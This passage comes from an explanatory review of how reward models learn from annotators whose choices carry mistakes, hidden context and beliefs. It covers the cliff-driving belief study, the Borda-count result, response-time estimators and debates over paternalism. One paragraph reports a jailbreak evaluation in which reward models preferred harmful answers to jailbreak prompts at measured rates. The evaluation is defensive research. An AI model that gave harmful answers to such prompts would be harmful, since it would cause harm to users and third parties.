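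Lang and Forré call the annotator's version the most speculative part of the proposal and suggest three ways to get it. The simplest is to give the reward model only what the annotator saw while it learns from the annotator's choices, which is otherwise close to ordinary RLHF. This suits the CUDA agent, whose annotator never saw the commands, but not answer B, whose error is in plain view, because a capable model may recognise an error that annotators missed.

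For errors that annotators could see but missed, Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to read as a typical human evaluator would, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They acknowledge that a prompt can change what a model writes without changing what it represents internally. An earlier version would help only if it missed the same errors people miss, and a model with less training has no particular reason to be fooled by a confident tone the way a hurried annotator is.

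### Beliefs about what the system can do

Annotators may also hold beliefs about the system that will learn from their choices. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but if an annotator prefers it and the trained car drives imperfectly, the car may go over the edge. The paper's model therefore values each action by what would follow if the system behaved as the annotator expects, whereas an earlier model assumed that the system would behave perfectly.

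In a simplified setting with noiseless choices, if an annotator misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained system provably loses at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each future step relative to the one before. At γ = 0.9, an error of 1 can cause a loss of up to 10, because the system may repeat the bad action many times.

A simulation on a small grid with cliffs tested how much the beliefs matter. The agent made random moves at a fixed rate, and simulated annotators assumed either the right rate or a wrong one. The table shows the average reward after training:

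| Agent's rate of random moves | Annotator assumes no random moves | Annotator assumes the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs about the agent's control helped when the agent was clumsy, since annotators who expected perfect control taught it to walk close to the cliffs. But at 10%, annotators who overrated the agent got clearly better results than those who judged it correctly, so accurate beliefs are not always best for training.

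In the human experiment, participants compared 15 pairs of videos of a simulated car. Each pair showed one faster and one more cautious style of driving, both legal. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. After attention checks and balancing, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the third.

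The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. The opening video could have changed which answers people felt sure of, so this filter may have contributed to the difference. Watching a crash may also make people more cautious about driving in general. When Dandekar and colleagues asked participants which skills the car needed, the replies were more negative after the crash video. This suggests that beliefs about the car did change, but it doesn't establish that those beliefs caused the change in preferences.

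They advise showing annotators representative examples of what the current system does before asking for comparisons. This takes less work than modelling the annotators' beliefs, because it makes those beliefs more accurate instead of correcting for them afterwards.

### What the developer has to know

A developer who wants to model annotators' beliefs could plant known errors in some answers and measure how often annotators notice them. The developer would need separate rates for confident and cautious answers, because people miss more errors in confident ones.

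It is harder to find out what annotators conclude when they notice no error. The A/B calculation assumed that they take B to be sound. Suppose instead they know that they catch only 30% of errors and that half of all answers like B contain one. After finding no error, they put the chance of one at 0.35 / 0.85 = 41%. B then looks slightly worse than A, and they choose A 53% of the time. Including the annotators who notice the error, A wins 59% of the time against a flawed B, so the better answer is correctly ranked higher. But A also wins 53% of the time against a sound B, when it should win only 38%. The sound answer is penalized for errors that annotators suspect but haven't found, as was the agent that stopped after the drivers.

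The detection rate is still enough to recover the flawed B's value if the developer measures the 53% on checked answers instead of assuming it. Recovering the sound B's value also requires the 41%, which depends on what annotators believe, not what they saw. Asking annotators how likely an unchecked answer is to contain an error might give a usable estimate, though their choices may not match the probabilities they state.

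None of the three papers tests its model on people's comparisons of language-model answers. Lang and colleagues used a synthetic annotator, Lang and Forré presented theory and left experiments to later work, and Dandekar and colleagues had participants judge driving. A modest first test could use the A/B correction. Researchers could plant errors in half of a set of confident answers, collect quick comparisons, and correct the shares with the measured detection rate. They could then check whether the corrected shares match the choices of annotators who know where the errors are.

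## Whether a distortion can be told apart from a value

In the running example, annotators choose the accurate answer A over the confident answer B in 38% of comparisons. Perhaps B's tone misleads them, and they would rate A 1 unit higher after checking the facts. Or perhaps they know about B's error and still want the more direct reply, so that B is better by half a unit by their own standards. Both explanations give A log-odds of −0.5:

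- value 1, distortion −1.5: 1 − 1.5 = −0.5
- value −0.5, distortion 0: −0.5 + 0 = −0.5

Choices depend only on the sum of value and distortion, so infinitely many other combinations of the two give the same result. The sum is *identifiable*, meaning that enough comparisons would determine it, but its two parts are not.

Every correction model therefore relies on an assumption from outside the data. Style control, for example, counts the whole effect of formatting as distortion, and most flip models assume that the majority is usually right.

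### Any preference fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this result. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

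Even then, any reward function fits any behaviour, because one can construct a planner that produces the observed actions whatever the person wants. Whatever an AI system then does on the person's behalf, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward function together. By this measure, three absurd descriptions of an annotator are about as simple as any description can be:

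- The annotator wants nothing and follows a fixed rule that happens to produce these choices.
- The annotator wants to make exactly these choices and is perfectly rational.
- The annotator wants to avoid exactly these choices and always does the opposite of what they want.

Each of these descriptions is little longer than a list of the choices. Every sensible description also has an opposite of about the same length. For example, someone who wants accurate answers and usually picks them makes the same choices as someone who wants inaccurate answers and usually fails to pick them.

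Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible description is longer than the absurd ones. It has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The results also assume a reasonable programming language, since for any description, someone could design a language in which that description is the shortest.

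The theorem shows that inferring preferences requires some assumption about what people want or how they go wrong, but that assumption may be modest. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal *normative assumptions* will be enough, with data supplying the rest. They point out that people constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes and often agree, which would be impossible without shared assumptions of this kind.

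In the A/B case, researchers could assume that annotators choose according to their values once they know about B's error. They could then tell some annotators about the error and see whether A's share rises to 73%. The assumption can be challenged, but it is much easier to defend than a complete theory of human bias.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Choices also depend on information that a reward model never receives, such as an annotator's income or whether they noticed an error. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this *hidden context*. They prove that ordinary reward-model training, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

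The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose a third answer, C, repeats B's error in clumsier prose. Sixty percent of the annotators notice the error and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40% miss it, dislike A's hedging, and rank the answers B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
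| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, but B has a higher average win rate because it always beats C. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these win rates scores B 0.3 above A. If the developer removed C from the data, A would score higher than B.

The same table could arise if nobody missed the error and 40% of annotators cared more about directness. It could also arise from strategic voting, if those 40% really rank A second but report it last to help B. Had they answered honestly, A's Borda count would have been 80% and A would have ranked first. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this incentive to misreport is a well-known weakness of the Borda count.

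Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users say whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose this information has a value of −1 for the 80% of users whose time it wastes and 10 for the other 20%. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But with β = 1 it wins only 42% of comparisons against other content, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

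Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking of answers by average value from comparisons affected by hidden context, however many comparisons there are. Ordinary training does recover the ranking when the errors from hidden context have the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. This condition is similar to the one Sun and colleagues require, but distortion violates it.

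Their alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible values instead of a single score. In one version, each answer has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and

P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A large s means that the answer's value depends heavily on something the model can't see. For a whole dataset, the statistic r² gives the share of the variation in value that the text explains.

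A test of this method used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Some annotators had been told to pick the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, but the model was not given the instruction behind each comparison. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data, and 0.53 for the two combined. The drop shows that the method detected the missing instruction.

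The ranges also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of these prompts. When the researchers scored each answer by the 1st percentile of its range, the figure fell to 20% in one version of the method and 13% in another. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

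A wide range shows that something unseen matters, but not whether it is a value or a mistake. In the three-answer example, the method would report the same disagreement whether 40% of annotators missed the error or accepted it. If B's tone swayed every annotator equally, there would be no disagreement to detect.

### Changing one thing at a time

An experiment can separate value from distortion if it changes one without changing the other. The table shows A's expected share under the two explanations of the running example. In the right-hand column, the annotators value a direct tone at 1.5 units and already know about B's error.

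| Change to the comparison | B's tone misleads annotators | Annotators value a direct tone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 38% |
| Repeat it | 38% | 38% |
| Rewrite B in a hedged tone, keeping the error | 73% | 73% |
| Point out B's error | 73% | 38% |

Ghafouri and colleagues used repeated and reworded items, which reveal unstable ratings. But these items can't distinguish a steady distortion from a steady preference, because both produce consistent answers.

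Revel and colleagues tested a reward model by rewriting answers. This method measures how much an answer's presentation matters, but it settles whether the effect is a mistake only when nobody would defend the feature as valuable, as with an answer's position on the screen.

Giving annotators more information, as Hsee and colleagues did with CD players, is the most useful of these changes because the two explanations predict different results. Comparing annotators who differ in time or expertise works similarly. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers. Someone who never noticed an error can't have decided to accept it, so probably much of the tolerance for errors in such data isn't a considered preference.

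This design could replace one distortion with another, because annotators who hear about an error from a researcher may feel obliged to penalise it. Giving them checked notes on both answers would reduce that pressure. Extra deliberation is also riskier for judgements of style than for judgements of fact, as Wilson and Schooler's jam study suggests.

Pairs with known answers are another source of outside information, and Chen and colleagues used them to find annotators who usually reversed their choices. Preferences have no correct answer, but questions about accuracy often do, so a developer could ask annotators which response is more accurate and, separately, which they prefer. If response A is more accurate, annotators who recognize this but prefer B have knowingly accepted the error, while those who choose B for both questions may have been misled.

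### Response times

Response times can show how strongly people prefer an answer. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses them to recover the average preference of annotators who differ from one another. It relies on the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence while deciding and the running total drifts towards the option they like more. The speed of the drift, v, is the difference in value between the options. The person chooses one option when the total reaches b and the other when it reaches −b.

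The probability of choosing A is then σ(2bv), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 2b. The model also predicts an average decision time of (b/v) × tanh(bv), which falls as the difference in value grows. In the Pell Grant example, users who would lose 1 unit take about 4.6 times as long to decide as users who would gain 10, so decision times contain the information about intensity that the choices leave out.

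The researchers' estimator weights each choice by a function of its response time, with the quickest choices counting most. If b is known, the average of the weighted choices equals the average difference in value, whatever the mix of annotators and even if each makes only one choice. If b is unknown, the method estimates it from the response times. Echenique and colleagues tested this method on simulated data and on real choices between sooner and later rewards. It did as well as a version given b in advance, while a method that used only the choices stayed biased however much data it had.

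Comparisons of chatbot answers are harder to time because longer answers take longer to read. The method also assumes that everyone has the same b, and standard preference datasets don't record response times.

More importantly for distortion, the drift reflects the values that annotators perceive. If B's tone adds 1.5 to its perceived value, the drift includes that 1.5, so the two explanations of the running example predict the same choices and response times. A striking cue could also speed up a mistaken choice, which would give that choice extra weight. Response times can help average over people who want different things, but they don't show who is mistaken.

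### Making people's choices fit the model

A developer can try to get people to choose in the way the training method assumes, instead of correcting their choices afterwards. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simple driving game. They taught participants how the game awarded points, then asked them to compare pairs of short paths. The researchers knew the underlying values because they had set the points themselves.

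People could judge a path in at least two ways. *Partial return* is the number of points earned along the path. *Regret* is how far the path falls short of the best possible driving. Suppose each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and the goal adds 50. A path that picks up a coin while heading away from the goal can have a higher partial return than one heading straight for it, but it has more regret. A training method that assumes one rule will misinterpret the preferences of people who use the other.

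The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards a chosen rule:

- **Displaying the numbers.** Participants saw each path's partial return or its regret, with no instruction to use it. In both cases, their choices followed the displayed quantity significantly more closely than a control group's did. The study kept data from 124 people across the three groups.
- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the quantities and practised choosing by it. This also brought choices significantly closer to the chosen rule in both cases, with 10 people per group.
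- **Changing the question.** Different wording moved choices in the intended direction, but the effect was significant only for some rules in some settings.

Displaying the numbers requires a known reward function, so it served as a proof of concept. Reward functions learned from the resulting choices led to near-optimal driving more often at most dataset sizes. Teaching people about regret also improved the learned reward functions, but teaching them about partial return led to comparatively poor ones, even though people followed that rule more closely. A closer fit between choices and the preference model therefore does not guarantee a better reward function.

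When participants learned a rule in one game and then made choices in another, only the partial return rule carried over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning about regret and then a new game tired participants. They note that most chatbot training compares single answers, for which these rules mostly agree, so they expect their approach to matter more for tasks with many steps.

The participants pursued points that the researchers had assigned. Real annotators have values of their own, and training them to follow a rule could change what they report without revealing what they want. A guideline that asks for politeness would have the same effect.

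### What a wrong correction costs

Suppose a developer subtracts 1.5 from B's log-odds to correct for its confident tone. If the tone misled annotators, the correction recovers A's true lead of 1. If annotators value directness, it turns B's true lead of 0.5 into a lead of 1 for A. Leaving the choices uncorrected risks an error of the same size in B's favor.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how accurate a model of human behaviour must be for the inferred reward to be accurate. They identify assumptions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model, so a more accurate model lowers the limit on how wrong the reward can be. They check their theory on control tasks with simulated and human data.

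When a correction subtracts a distortion term d, a mistake of 0.2 in d causes a mistake of 0.2 in the inferred difference. Corrections that divide by a small number can be much more sensitive to such errors. If A wins 52% of records and the flip probability is 0.45, the corrected share is (0.52 − 0.45) / 0.1 = 70%. If a developer assumes a flip probability of 0.48 instead, the corrected share is (0.52 − 0.48) / 0.04 = 100%.

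Choosing the wrong kind of model can be worse than misjudging the size of a bias. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared several models on random decision problems and an autonomous driving task. Some of their simulated people were myopic, meaning they ignored consequences beyond the near future. Treating them as noisy but otherwise rational made the inferred rewards much worse. But in many cases, a model with the right type of irrationality and the wrong strength did much better than the noisy-rational model.

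The running example works the same way. Once the developer knows that tone misleads annotators, removing more than 0.5 puts A ahead, although only removing 1.5 gives the right margin. Establishing that tone misleads them is harder.

Chan and colleagues also found that irrational behaviour can reveal more about what people want than rational behaviour does, if the irrationality is modelled correctly. For example, a perfectly consistent annotator always picks A over B, whether A is better by 0.1 or by 10, but when an annotator makes random errors, how often they pick A shows roughly how much better it is.

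Requiring people to answer when they are undecided can also cause errors. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) simulated someone choosing among candidates with five features, as a doctor might when allocating a kidney. The simulated person was sometimes torn between important features, or found that none of the features mattered much. The learning algorithm assumed ordinary Bradley-Terry choices throughout. The losses below are shares of the value at stake, averaged over 40 sets of true feature weights.

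| What the person does when undecided | Bias in the learned weights | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | No consistent direction | 0.5% | 21% |
| Goes by their most important feature that separates the two | Towards their top priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like themselves | Towards their own traits | 2.6% | 39% |

When people answered according to the assumed model even while undecided, the error in the weights was negligible. Under the other three rules, the error was between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error. The average loss was still small, because a candidate chosen with slightly wrong weights is usually still good. The worst-case losses are more worrying for AI training, since optimisation can favour the answers that a reward model overrates.

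Flanigan and Si also found that letting people say they were undecided could considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn their priorities. But some priorities concern a system's decisions as a whole, such as wanting its harms not to fall disproportionately on one group. Flanigan and Si prove that the strongest priorities of this kind can't be detected in case-by-case comparisons, so no correction could recover them.

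### Who decides what counts as a mistake

Supporters of correction say it recovers what annotators would endorse with better information. Critics reply that it replaces people's choices with the modeller's. Horter and colleagues, who had a language model judge which choices were biased, acknowledge this risk of paternalism. They respond that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that systems whose advice others may accept with little questioning should not learn the mental shortcuts that help people decide quickly.

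This defence works well for the Linda problem, where most people would presumably accept the correction once they understood it. In other cases, experts and ordinary people disagree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people break a standard rule of rational choice. Participants disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side, so what people would endorse on reflection can depend on which arguments they hear.

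Annotators may also deliberately give answers that differ from their private preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers because they believed the answers would train an AI system. Some overrode their own judgment to teach the system a norm they approved of. Correcting their answers to match their private preferences would remove the norm they were trying to teach.

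Ordinary training on uncorrected choices also involves a judgment about what annotators want, because it treats the whole effect of B's tone as value.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that designers' right to overrule annotators depends on the role annotators play. When annotation is an *extension* of the designers' judgment, annotators apply the designers' standards to cases the designers have no time to judge. OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences, and they preferred annotators who agreed with them. Designers may then overrule annotators freely, and they don't need to separate an annotator's values from distortion because they aren't trying to capture the annotator's values.

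When annotation is *evidence*, annotators provide information about facts or about a community's views. Designers may then correct a biased source, but they need a reason to think it is biased. The right correction also depends on what the evidence is about. If a developer wants to know what a community finds offensive, removing social desirability bias makes the estimate more accurate, but removing sincere opinions that the developer considers irrational makes it less accurate.

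When annotators have *authority*, they get a say in how the system behaves because they represent the public, somewhat like a small legislature. Designers can't set aside the annotators' decision merely because the designers think it is wrong. In the running example, this is a reason to tell annotators about B's error before they choose, rather than adjust their choices afterwards.

Coyne recommends dividing annotation by task. Designers could decide on style, annotators could supply evidence about medication doses or offensive language, and a representative group could decide how a chatbot handles political controversies. This division would also make it easier to tell distortions from values. Asking about accuracy and tone separately gives a developer two measurements instead of one combined score, and the developer can check the accuracy judgments against known answers.

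Coyne also warns against describing annotators as having one role while using them in another. A company might say that its system reflects the judgment of a representative public while selecting and overruling annotators to match its own views. If the system then causes harm, the annotators appear partly responsible, although the company kept control. An undisclosed correction could have the same effect, since outsiders could not tell which preferences came from the annotators and which came from the company's model of their mistakes.
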